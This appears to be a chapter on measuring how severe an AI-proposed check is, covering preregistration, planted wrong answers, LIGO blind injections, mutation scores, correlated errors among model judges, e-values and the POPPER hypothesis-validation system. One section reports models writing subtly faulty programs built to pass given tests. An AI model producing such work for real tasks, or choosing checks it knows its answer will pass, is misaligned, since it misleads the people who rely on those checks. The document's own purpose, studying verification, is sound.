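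*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this approach to applicants who collect evidence over time and stop when they like. The regulator grants rewards when a measure of the evidence reaches certain levels. If the drug is useless, a suitable measure has at most a 1/*a* probability of ever reaching level *a*, like the likelihood ratios discussed earlier. For a trial that costs $10 million, the regulator could offer $100 million at level 20 and another $250 million at level 50. A company with a useless drug can expect at most 100/20 + 250/50 = $10 million in rewards, so it can't profit on average, no matter when it stops.

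Strict thresholds also keep out good products. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) look for the *p*-value threshold that best balances this mistake against that of approving bad products, when companies decide whether to apply. They compare their model with data on drug approvals.

### Fixing the check in advance

Scientists try to prevent selection among results with *preregistration*, a time-stamped record of a study's hypotheses, methods and analyses made before the study begins. US law similarly requires clinical trials to specify in advance the outcomes they will measure. Mayo argues that preregistration lets other people see what the researchers planned, and so judge whether the method could have exposed a false claim. If the AI had to name one of its fourteen checks beforehand, the false pass rate would stay at 5%.

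She considers some searches legitimate, such as DNA matching. If the probability of a false match between two people is one in a billion, police can compare a sample with a million innocent people and have only a 0.1% chance of a false match. A long search does little harm if each comparison is severe enough.

Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, argues that preregistration doesn't help in judging severity as Popper defined it. Rubin uses a simpler version of Popper's measure, the ratio of the two probabilities in the formula given earlier, which doesn't depend on how researchers chose the hypothesis or the evidence. Popper demanded sincere attempts at refutation, but Rubin says Popper didn't mean the researcher's private motives. On Rubin's reading, a test is sincere if its result would be surprising given existing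 knowledge and if an accepted rival theory predicts something else. Other scientists can judge both conditions in public, even if the researcher chose the test for a bad reason.

Mayo replies that someone who cherry-picks isn't sincerely trying to find flaws, and that Popper's approach relies on readers to notice this using their own, possibly biased, judgement. Rubin answers that the criticism comes from a community of scientists with different biases.

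Rubin seems to be right about Popper's measure, but people who have to decide whether to accept an AI's answer also need to know how often they would accept a wrong one. If the answer was very improbable beforehand, Popper's ratio for the check that passed is about 16, whether the AI ran one check or fourteen. But anyone who accepts answers on that basis will accept 5% of the wrong ones if the AI runs one check and 51% if it runs up to fourteen. Public criticism can't correct for the thirteen failed checks if nobody knows about them.

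Rubin also denies that unrelated tests affect a claim's error rate. If a researcher tests several hypotheses but draws a conclusion about only one, based on a single test of it, the error rate for that conclusion is still 5%. This is reasonable when the hypotheses are about different things. But the AI's fourteen checks all concern the same answer, and a pass on any of them would have led people to accept it.

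Rubin's other argument accepts Mayo's definition. Supporters of preregistration often call it "a plan, not a prison", and let researchers deviate from the plan when something unexpected happens. For example, researchers may switch to a different significance test if the two groups vary by different amounts. Even a sensible change of this kind means the procedure would use different tests on different samples, which raises its false pass rate. Nobody can calculate that rate, because nobody can list every deviation that researchers would make in other circumstances. Rubin concludes that an adjustable plan is no better than no plan for judging severity. Across five fields, about three quarters of preregistered studies deviate from their plans.

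This conclusion is too strong. We can know that the rate has an upper limit without knowing the exact rate. If a plan allows only two tests, each with a false pass rate of 5%, the combined rate can't exceed 10%. Rubin mentions a proposal to make plans more definite by writing them as computer code that analyses the data and evaluates the result automatically. An AI can easily write such code and include what to do if the groups vary by different amounts, so that the foreseen changes become part of a fixed procedure. If something happens that the code doesn't cover, people can treat the revised analysis as a new check and run it on new data.

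Rubin agrees that preregistration helps when the procedure really is fixed and people know its background conditions well. His example is quality control in industrial production, which is close to the situation at the factory. He warns that in other settings a registered plan can make researchers reluctant to switch to a better test, or give a lucky guess more credit than it deserves.

Fixing the check in advance doesn't help if the AI can predict which check its answer will pass, or if the check shares the AI's mistake. In either case, the AI can still register its check, run it as planned and report the result truthfully. With the ten checks that each miss a different error, people could draw one at random after the AI has committed to its answer, which brings the false pass rate back to 0.1. This doesn't help if all the checks on the list miss the same error, so somebody other than the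 AI should also contribute to the list.

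## How can a check's severity be measured before it is accepted?

Before relying on a check from an AI, people can estimate its false pass rate by calculating it from a statistical model of each rival answer, or by running the check on answers they know are wrong and counting what fraction pass. Doing both is usually worthwhile, because the calculation may rest on a false assumption that a trial run would reveal.

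### Calculating the false pass rate

The calculation starts from a written pass criterion and a list of every rival answer that anyone involved can think of. People also need to decide how strong the evidence has to be. Pollanen (2026), in *The Certainty Bound*, solves Bayes' rule for the lowest likelihood ratio at which a pass lifts an answer from probability π to a target *q*:

$$\frac{t}{f} \ge \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

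To reach a probability of 0.95, the ratio must be at least 19 if the answer's initial probability was 0.5, and at least 171 if it was 0.1. Pollanen uses this to show why larger studies can't make significant results reliable in a field that tests improbable hypotheses at a fixed 5% significance level. At that level, the ratio can't exceed 20 however large the study is, so a significant result can raise a hypothesis's probability from 0.1 to at most 0.69.

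The factory's Check 2 has a ratio of 58 against a harmless reagent, which seems to be plenty. But that figure assumes that all eighteen batches vary independently. Suppose the factory makes nine batches a day, and whole days also differ from each other, with a standard deviation of 2 points, perhaps because of the weather. If staff make the nine old-reagent batches on Monday and the nine new ones on Tuesday, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

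$$\sqrt{2 + 2 \times 2^2} = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$$

instead of 1.41. The false pass rate rises from 0.017 to 0.17, the true pass rate falls to 0.83, and the ratio drops to 4.8. The AI's description of the check would read the same in both cases.

### Planting wrong answers

A trial run can expose such a mistake even if nobody suspects it. The simplest wrong answer to plant is the unrepaired state. Xu and Wu, for example, reran agents' tests on the original buggy programs. At the factory, staff would use the old reagent in all eighteen batches but treat nine of them as if they contained the new one. An empty answer, such as a program that returns nothing, will expose a vacuous check.

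Old data can often replace new experiments. The 200 batches made since the trouble began all used the old reagent, so the reagent can't cause any difference between them. The managers could repeatedly draw eighteen of these batches at random, label nine of them "new", and see how often Check 2 passes. However, shuffling the batches mixes the days together and would give a false pass rate of only about 0.04. To keep the days intact, they should cut the records into eleven consecutive runs of eighteen batches and compare the first nine in each run with the last nine. If two runs pass, the managers should distrust the calculated false pass rate of 0.017, because at that rate two or more of the eleven would pass only 1.4% of the time.

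Earlier failed attempts at the same task are often the most realistic wrong answers. Lu and colleagues used agents' rejected patches this way. Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026) do the same in *OmniCode*, a set of programming tasks for AI agents. They had several small models try to fix each bug and kept up to three plausible but failed patches. An agent's tests succeed only if they accept the correct fix and reject every bad patch. The highest success rate in any of three programming languages was 25.0%, by DeepSeek-V3.1 on C++.

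### What the count proves

If a check has a false pass rate of *f*, the probability that none of *n* independent planted answers passes is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The largest *f* that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

$$f_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 60 planted wrong answers passes the check, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false pass rate is 4.9%. If one passes, the bound is 7.7%. With only three planted answers, as in many of Sonwane and colleagues' tasks, the bound is 63% even if none passes.

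These bounds are pessimistic by design. Someone who initially considered every false pass rate from 0 to 1 equally likely would, after 60 clean runs, expect the next wrong answer to pass with a probability of 1/62, or 1.6%. But people who want some assurance that a check is severe enough should use the bound, and the number of planted answers they need then grows quickly as the AI's answer becomes less probable:

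| Probability before the check | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 0.95 | Planted wrong answers that must all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 56 |
| 0.1 | 171 | 511 |
| 0.01 | 1,881 | 5,634 |

The last column assumes that every right answer passes. This many runs is feasible for software tests that take seconds. For Check 2, even 56 runs would take 1,008 batches, and a check with a false pass rate of 0.017 would have only a 38% chance of producing no false passes in those runs. Planted answers at the factory can therefore reveal a serious mistake in the calculation, but they can't replace the calculation.

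The formula also assumes that the planted answers are independent. Sixty versions of six mistakes may provide little more information than six independent answers, for which the bound is 39%. The bound applies only to errors like the planted ones. Sixty runs with a harmless reagent would not show how Check 2 handles a dirty production line.

A check that rejects everything would also reject every planted wrong answer, so people have to run the check on right answers too. If 20 right answers all pass, the true pass rate is at least 0.86, with 95% confidence. Combined with 60 wrong answers that all fail, this gives a likelihood ratio of at least 0.86/0.049, or about 18, which is just short of the 19 needed to raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.95.

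### Blind injections in gravitational-wave detectors

Physicists have planted signals in their own experiments on a large scale. The LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy look for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space-time, by measuring how far apart their mirrors are. Staff can imitate a wave by moving the mirrors, and they usually mark these *hardware injections* in the data. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) describes a blind injection challenge, in which staff may add a few unmarked signals and the analysts don't learn until afterwards whether there were any. Since there may be none, the analysts can't dismiss a promising event as a probable test.

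The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves* describes the best-known case. On 16 September 2010, the detectors recorded what looked like two stars or black holes spiralling into each other. The analysts spent months on the event and estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the first direct detection of gravitational waves and voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. In March 2011, they opened a sealed envelope and learned that colleagues had planted the signal. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) reports that the search found no real gravitational waves.

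The injection imitated a real signal, so it tested the true pass rate, meaning whether the collaboration would find and recognise a real wave. The figure of once in 7,000 years is the false pass rate, which needed a different method. Physicists usually estimate such rates by shuffling data again, this time shifting one detector's data in time relative to another's so that any remaining coincidences must be due to chance. The analysts also knew they could not exclude a blind injection, because it would produce exactly the same data as a real wave.

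An earlier challenge exposed a weakness in the procedure. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that a planted signal fell in a period of strong ground vibration at the Livingston detector in Louisiana. A rule that discards data from such periods removed it from the main list of events. The analysts had also planned to search the discarded periods for strong signals, but the organisers revealed the planted signal before that search took place, so nobody learned whether the analysts would have found it without help.

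Planted answers can contain errors. The team behind the 2010 injection used outdated software with two bugs, which made the signal appear to come from the wrong part of the sky and a neutron star look like a black hole. The analysts' first estimates of the source were therefore wrong, though their methods were sound.

LIGO made no blind injections in the first run of its upgraded detectors, but it still adds simulated signals that are marked as such. In *Investigating Hardware Injections in LIGO O3 Data*, Tau and Whelan (2025) searched for two simulated signals of a spinning neutron star. Staff had added them before anyone cleaned the data, so the search also tested the cleaning. To verify the second signal, they ran a deeper search at its exact parameters, which was possible only because they knew what had been added.

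The factory could copy the blind version cheaply. A manager would fill all eighteen containers with old reagent, label nine of them "new", and tell nobody. If staff report a pass, something is wrong with the way they make, measure or compare the batches. On other occasions, the manager should leave the containers alone, so staff can't assume a surprising result is a test.

### Mutation scores

Programmers have a standard method of planting errors, called *mutation testing*. They start with a program that they believe is right. A tool makes many copies of it, called mutants, each with one small change, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The tool then runs the tests on every mutant. If a test fails, it has *killed* the mutant. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests kill, and one minus the score estimates the false pass rate for errors of this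 kind. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program. They aren't wrong, so they don't belong in the score, but no general method can identify all of them.

The same idea works when the check is a proof. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) studied specifications that language models wrote in the Java Modeling Language (JML). A specification consists of a *precondition*, which states the inputs a program accepts, and a *postcondition*, which states what must be true of its output. A verifier tries to prove that the program meets the specification.

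One of the programs changes the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model's postcondition requires only that a lower-case letter produce some upper-case letter, so a program that turned "b" into "Q" would satisfy it. The precondition also excludes "+", which the program handles correctly. The verifier accepts this specification. It also accepts an empty one, whose postcondition is simply "true". An earlier benchmark's scoring method, which uses 33 mutants of the program, separates them:

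| Specification | Mutants rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 of 33 | 0.09 |
| Written by the model | 12 of 33 | 0.36 |
| Exact | 31 of 33 | 0.94 |

Two of the mutants behave exactly like the original and shouldn't be rejected. The exact specification rejected all the others, but with only 31 real errors tested, the upper bound on its false pass rate is still 9%. The empty specification can't detect any errors, so its true score is zero. It got credit for three mutants because the verifier couldn't complete an unrelated proof about them, and the scoring method counts every failed proof as a detected error. The model's specification let through at least 19 of the 31 real errors, so a pass on it has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.6, lower than the ratio for the factory's Check 1.

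Weak specifications are common. Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 that a verifier had accepted, and 22.7% of them had no postcondition.

A mutation score means little without a true pass rate. On the earlier benchmark, CodeLlama-34B got a perfect mutation score, but the score covered only the 0.1% of its specifications that the verifier had accepted. Misu and colleagues therefore report separate scores for accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Their tool pairs an input with a right or wrong output, then runs the verifier to try to prove either that the specification allows the pair or that it forbids it. If neither proof succeeds, the case doesn't count. By this method, 35.6% of the accepted specifications both allowed most right outputs and rejected most wrong ones. The tool's overall verdict agreed with two human raters on only 67 of 100 specifications.

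*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses planted wrong outputs to train models to write better specifications. In one example, a program should return the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. The planted outputs are 14, 100 and 3 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, and 99 for the empty list. A specification that only requires the output for a non-empty list to be at least as large as every number in it rejects one of the four. If it also requires the output to be in the list, it rejects three. Neither version covers the empty list, so both accept 99.

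Huang and colleagues warn that a perfect score may mean either that the specification is exact or that the planted outputs missed its weakness. They therefore have a language model look for wrong outputs that the specification might still allow, and add those to the set.

### Wrong answers written to pass

People can have a language model study a check and write a wrong answer that passes it, instead of planting errors at random. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) gave models a programming problem, a correct solution and its tests, and asked for a subtly faulty program that would pass those tests. They then ran a much larger set of tests to confirm whether the program was faulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 87.8% of 164 short Python problems with its first attempt, and on 98.2% with up to three attempts and feedback after each failure.

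How severe the original tests appear therefore depends on who writes the wrong answers. Counting only programs that ran and that one of the two sets of tests showed to be faulty, the results were:

| Source of the faulty programs | Faulty programs | Passed the original tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that makes changes by fixed rules | 1,599 | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro without the tests | 163 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with the tests | 148 | 97% |

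The 97% shows that for almost every problem, some wrong program passes the tests. This matters if the AI that proposed the tests may know or share their blind spot, and it matters to people who judge a check by its lowest severity because they can't say which errors are likely. The figures of 8% and 12% are probably better guides to how many of programmers' ordinary mistakes the tests would pass.

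Each faulty program also shows how to improve the tests, since it comes with an input on which it fails. Even the larger set of tests had gaps. Across this set of problems and a second one, Gemini wrote 65 programs that passed every test, and one of the researchers examined them by hand. Nine were equivalent to the correct solution, seven exploited an unclear problem statement, and the other 49 were faulty. For example, one problem asks how often one piece of text occurs in another, and no test tried an empty piece of text.

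### Errors that nobody planted

A good score on one kind of planted error doesn't guarantee a good score on another. In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) tested postconditions for 420 Python and Java methods from real projects. They made some mutants by fixed rules and had a language model write the others. On average, 7% to 31% of the postconditions that caught every mutant of one kind missed at least one of the other kind, depending on the programming language and what information the models had. The higher averages partly reflect the weakest model, which had one figure of 83%. GPT-5's figures ranged from 4% to 19%.

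Using too few mutants also makes a check look better than it is. When Zhang and Zhai used all their mutants, about 24 per method, 26% of GPT-5's postconditions seemed complete, but with only a tenth of the mutants, 33% did. The share hardly changed as the last fifth of the mutants were added, but this shows only that more mutants of the same kinds would make little difference.

Zhang and Zhai used artificial bugs, called mutants, because each correct version of a program usually has only one recorded faulty version. Real bugs would be more convincing, but they cite earlier evidence that tests which catch mutants also tend to catch real faults.

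*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examined this link in tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models saw the correct version of each method, the tests from models with higher mutation scores also caught more real bugs (a correlation of 0.86). But the correlation was weak across different groups of test suites by the same model. A mutation score can therefore help people choose a model to write their tests, but it is much less useful for choosing among one model's tests, which is closer to the decision people face when an AI proposes a check.

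Mutation testing is unreliable when the program itself may be wrong, because it begins with tests that the original program passes and so excludes those that would reveal a fault in it. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues didn't calculate mutation scores for tests written from buggy code. One of their examples is a method that should treat two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters. The buggy version gets this wrong when the texts are stored in different formats, and a model given this version wrote a test requiring them to be unequal. If a mutant repaired the bug, this test would kill it, and the mutation score would go up.

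An AI's answer, like a program under test, may itself be wrong. The methods of Misu and of Huang and their colleagues have the same limitation, because they treat the outputs of the program under study as correct. People should therefore make planted wrong answers from a solution that they have good independent reason to trust, perhaps one to a similar question that has already been settled, since altering a wrong answer may produce the right one.

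### Deciding whether to accept the check

Once people know the check's false pass rate for each rival, they can accept the check, tighten it, add another check aimed at a rival it can't exclude, or record that a pass excludes only certain errors. They can decide differently for each rival.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, propose recording such decisions about AI-written software in a contract that a person approves before the program exists. The contract lists what the program must do and what evidence each claim requires. In one example, tests must kill every mutant of the code that controls access to documents. The final report lists which claims the evidence supports, which it contradicts and which nobody verified, and a person then decides whether to release the program. Sion and April avoid a single trust score because nobody knows how to combine such different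 kinds of evidence.

Their experiment tested a different part of the proposal, that the AI that builds a program shouldn't also verify it. They planted 46 faults in three services. Tests written in a fresh context, without access to the builder's work, caught more of the faults than the builder's own tests did. Having another company's model write the independent tests didn't increase the number caught. The independent tests occasionally rejected correct code, which is another reason to test a check on correct answers.

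Suppose the factory's managers go through Check 2 in this way. They want to raise the probability that the AI's answer is right from 0.5 to 0.95, so they need a ratio of 19. The AI has proposed making the two kinds of batches on different days, which gives a ratio of only 4.8 against a harmless reagent. Requiring a rise of at least 6.5 points would increase the ratio to 22, but a right answer would then fail 56% of the time. Making one batch of each kind every day for nine days would bring the ratio back to 58, because the differences between days cancel out.

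Contamination might still cause a loss of only 2 points, in which case the answer would pass a test of nine batches of each kind with probability 0.24. With thirteen batches of each kind and a threshold of 4 points, that probability falls to 0.045, while a right answer passes with probability 0.955, making it 21 times as likely to pass. Staff clean the dirty line before they begin.

One manager then suggests an explanation nobody had listed, that the old reagent may have lost strength with age without being contaminated. Fresh reagent would restore the yield in either case, so no number of batches can distinguish the two. The managers add the chemical assay mentioned earlier, whose ratio against this rival is 0.90/0.05 = 18 if false alarms are no more common in aged reagent.

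| Rival answer | False pass rate, check as proposed | False pass rate, revised check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagent is harmless | 0.17 | 0.0003 | Tighten, then accept |
| Contamination costs only 2 points | 0.38 | 0.045 | Tighten, then accept |
| Line was dirty and staff clean it | 0.83 | 0.0003 | Clean the line first, then accept |
| Old reagent has aged | 0.83 | 0.955 | Add the assay |
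| A cause that nobody has listed | Unknown | Unknown | Record |

The revised yield check takes 26 batches instead of 18. Before making them, the managers can try the new design on their records by drawing two batches from each of thirteen days and labelling one of each pair "new" at random. If they go ahead and the check passes, they should record that the result counts strongly against a harmless reagent, a dirty line and a loss of 2 points or less. They should also note that the check can't distinguish contamination from age, and that it would probably have passed with a loss of 5 points too.

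## How much do several passed checks prove together?

The factory's managers now have two checks, the revised yield comparison and the chemical assay. Multiplying their false pass rates gives the probability that a wrong answer passes both only if the checks' errors are independent. Suppose each of five checks passes a wrong answer half the time. If their errors are independent, all five pass it with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If they all miss the same wrong answers, the probability is still 50%, so the last four checks add no evidence.

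In general, two checks both pass a wrong answer with probability

$$f_{1,2} = f_1 \times f_{2|1}$$

where the last term is the probability that the second check passes a wrong answer that has already passed the first. If the old reagent has merely aged, a second yield comparison is as likely to pass as it would be if the AI were right, so repeating the comparison doesn't help. The assay passes an aged reagent only 5% of the time, whatever the yields were, so it brings the joint false pass rate down from 0.955 to 0.048.

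A shared mistake can limit how much any number of checks proves. If one in five of the AI's wrong answers comes from a misunderstanding that makes all its checks pass, the chance that a wrong answer passes every check is at least 0.2, even with a hundred checks. Passing them all then raises the probability that an answer is correct from 0.5 to at most 0.83.

### Do programs written by language models fail independently?

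Software engineers have studied this problem since the late 1970s because of *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program and a majority vote decides each output. The vote removes most errors if the versions fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs by different people often failed on the same inputs.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with twelve language models. The models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages, and the researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests. For each pair of the remaining faulty programs, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. If two programs each fail 4 of 10 tests, for example, they would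 share 1.6 failures on average by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The average pair was 2.04 standard deviations above chance, or about 3.2 shared failures in this example. The excess was statistically significant for 65.9% of pairs, and for 71.8% on tests of extreme or unusual inputs.

Some of this excess arises because certain tests are harder than others for every program. The excess is therefore weaker evidence that the models work in similar ways, but shared failures make a vote less reliable whatever their cause. Votes among three or five programs achieved only 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was 24% to 27%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, and no pair of models did better than the best single model.

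Programs that fail on different inputs can also share a mistake. On one problem, 34 faulty programs had 16 different patterns of failure, but most of the programs relied on overall quantities, such as the dimensions of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Someone who saw only the test results would have thought the programs were much more varied than they were.

Nogueira and colleagues studied programs instead of checks, and they left out the largest models of the time. The stronger models they included had less in common with other models, so newer ones may do better. Still, the results suggest that asking one model for five checks, or rewording the request five times, yields much less than five independent checks. Checks from different models are better, but it isn't safe to assume those are independent either.

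### How many independent checks is a panel worth?

Researchers who use language models as judges have put a number on this loss. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

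$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

People disagreed a lot about a third of the sentences, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings. But Kohli got a similar figure, 2.0, when the judges chose the better of two replies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that another panel of ten judges was worth 3.51, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

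Correlations of this size would greatly weaken the five checks from the start of this section. A simple model is that in 39% of cases all five give the same verdict, and in the rest they err independently. If right answers always pass, the results are:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that a wrong answer passes all five | 3% | 21% | 50% |
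| Likelihood ratio of five passes | 32 | 4.7 | 2 |
| Probability of the answer, from 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

An average correlation can also undervalue a check. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that such averages aren't designed to detect a signal whose value is concentrated in a few identifiable cases. The assay, for example, may add little against a harmless reagent, which the yield comparison already excludes, but it is the factory's only protection against an aged one. A further check is therefore worth adding if it catches errors the others miss, which usually means using a different source of evidence.

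### E-values

Even if the tests are suitable, people who run them one after another need a rule for combining the results and deciding when to stop. One tool is the *e-value*, a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout from a one-euro bet against the null hypothesis, at odds that don't favour the gambler if that hypothesis is true. For example, a check with a false pass rate of 5% could pay 20 euros for a pass and nothing for a failure. A likelihood ratio is also an e-value when the null hypothesis specifies exact probabilities.

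A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis because large e-values are rare when that hypothesis is true. E-values are never negative and average at most 1 under a true null hypothesis, so the probability of reaching 1/α is at most α. People who reject the null hypothesis only when the e-value reaches 10 will therefore reject a true one at most 10% of the time.

To combine several tests, the gambler stakes everything on each new bet, so the e-values multiply. Write *Eᵢ* for the winnings after *i* tests and *eᵢ* for the latest e-value. If each bet is fair or worse given everything seen so far, then

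$$\mathbb{E}[E_i \mid \text{past}] = E_{i-1} \times \mathbb{E}[e_i \mid \text{past}] \le E_{i-1}$$

The expected winnings never rise, so a gambler who uses the results so far to decide when to stop still can't expect to end with more than the original euro. The 10% limit therefore holds even for people who check the total after every test and stop as soon as it reaches 10.

The tests don't have to be independent, but each bet must be fair to someone who knows the earlier results. Counting the same test twice breaks this condition. If the test pays 20 euros with probability 0.05, the product of the two copies is 400 with probability 0.05, so its expected value is 20 instead of 1. The average of the two copies is still a valid e-value. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) lists both averaging e-values and multiplying independent ones, and notes that *p*-values usually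 need special corrections when tests are dependent or sequential.

### How POPPER works

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system built around this rule and named after the philosopher. A user gives it a hypothesis, such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2". Interleukin-2 is a signalling protein of the immune system, and the null hypothesis is that ZAP70 doesn't regulate its production.

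One AI agent proposes a *sub-hypothesis*, a more specific claim that available data can test, then criticises and revises it. The agent sees descriptions of the data tables and the results of earlier tests, but it isn't supposed to see the data for the next test. A language model then scores the proposal's relevance to the main hypothesis from 0.1 to 1. In the published examples, proposals that scored 0.8 went ahead and those that scored 0.6 did not. Another agent writes and runs the analysis and reports a *p*-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null sub-hypothesis is true.

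POPPER converts each *p*-value into an e-value with the formula

$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa-1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1$$

If the null sub-hypothesis is true, a valid *p*-value from a continuous measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of *e* is then the area under the curve of *e* against *p* from 0 to 1, which is 1. POPPER multiplies the e-values from its tests and declares the hypothesis validated if the product reaches 10, for a nominal error rate of 10%. Otherwise it proposes another test, up to a limit of three or five tests.

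The totals that Huang and colleagues print fit κ = 0.5, which makes each e-value 0.5/√*p*. For ZAP70, the calculation is:

| Test | *p*-value | e-value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does its protein bind to proteins of the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does its activity rise and fall with that of the pathway's genes? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that change its activity also affect the pathway? | none | 0.5 | 1.33 |
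| Are rare variants of it associated with immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.7 |

The printed total is 30.78, and rounding of the *p*-values explains the difference. The third test produced no result, so the total fits only if POPPER counted it as *p* = 1. Leaving it out would have doubled the total. Huang and colleagues say that the procedure records a failed attempt and moves on, but they warn in a footnote that ignoring failures can invalidate the e-value if tests are more likely to fail when their results would have been unfavourable. Counting the failed test as *p* = 1 is therefore safer than leaving it out.

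With κ = 0.5, a single test reaches an e-value of 10 only if its *p*-value is 0.0025 or less, which is a strict threshold. But the formula penalizes bad results only lightly, because no result can reduce the total by more than half. Even after four tests with a *p*-value of 1, a fifth with a *p*-value below 0.00001 would validate the hypothesis.

### How often did POPPER validate false hypotheses?

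Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 published findings from six fields, and on two sets of 20 genes that regulate interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma, another immune signalling protein. To create false hypotheses, they shuffled the columns of the data tables, which destroys the associations between them. The main experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| | False, six fields | False, interleukin-2 | False, interferon-gamma | True, six fields | True, interleukin-2 | True, interferon-gamma |
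|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |
| Without the relevance screen | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% | 61.0% | 89.7% | 71.7% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% | 74.1% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| One agent that reasons and writes code | 7.8% | 0% | 0% | 38.3% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The figures are the shares of false and true hypotheses that each system validated. Fisher's method, an older way to combine *p*-values, assumes that the tests are independent and doesn't account for stopping early. It validated two to three times as many false hypotheses as POPPER. The single agent validated few false hypotheses about genes because it rarely validated any hypothesis.

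Dividing POPPER's true pass rate by its false pass rate gives a likelihood ratio between 6 and 7. A validation therefore raises a probability of 0.5 to between 0.86 and 0.88, which makes it useful evidence but much weaker than a pass on the factory's Check 2. On the interleukin-2 task, a failure to validate lowers a probability of 0.5 only to 0.31, because POPPER misses 42% of the true hypotheses.

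POPPER's results depended heavily on the model it used. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, it validated 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses and 83.5% of the true ones, so a validation was almost no evidence that a hypothesis was true. With OpenAI's o1, it validated 3.1% of the false hypotheses and 33.6% of the true ones, a rate about 11 times as high for the true ones. Newer models have since superseded all of these and would probably make fewer mistakes in designing and running the tests.

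POPPER also did about as well as nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians, who had the same data and took almost ten times as long. Each expert examined two hypotheses, so the comparison covers only nine true and nine false ones. Even someone who correctly rejected all nine false hypotheses could have a false pass rate as high as 28% (the 95% upper confidence bound). The study shows that POPPER saves time, but it is too small to show that POPPER's judgements are as good as the experts'.

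Most of the system's failures came from poor judgement about tests. The model o1 sorted 128 failed runs by cause, and the researchers agreed with 93% of the labels they inspected. In 36% of the failures, an agent misinterpreted a *p*-value. In 28%, it found no effective test, and in 17%, it chose a test that could succeed even if the main hypothesis was false. Only one run contained invented data or results. Ding and colleagues similarly observed that AI systems can now compute a *p*-value automatically, but not decide whether the test behind it is appropriate.

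### What the 10% guarantee requires

Huang and colleagues prove the 10% limit under three conditions. First, if the main hypothesis is false, every null sub-hypothesis must be true. Second, the choice of each test must not depend on the data it will use, and the models must not have learned about those data in training. Third, the decision to stop must depend only on results already seen, which is easy to ensure because a fixed rule makes the decision. Huang and colleagues say that an arbitrary language model doesn't naturally satisfy the conditions, and that their safeguards meet them only approximately.

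The measured error rates suggest that the conditions often failed. If the *p*-values had been valid, with κ = 0.5, a false hypothesis would have reached a total of 10 in fewer than 2% of runs with up to three tests, and fewer than 4% with up to five. The measured rate was 10.3% for the six fields, where runs had at most three tests, and it varied by only about 2 percentage points between repeated runs. The 8% rate on the gene tasks also suggests that the conditions failed, though those rates varied more. POPPER stayed near its nominal 10% because its conversion formula was conservative enough to compensate for invalid tests.

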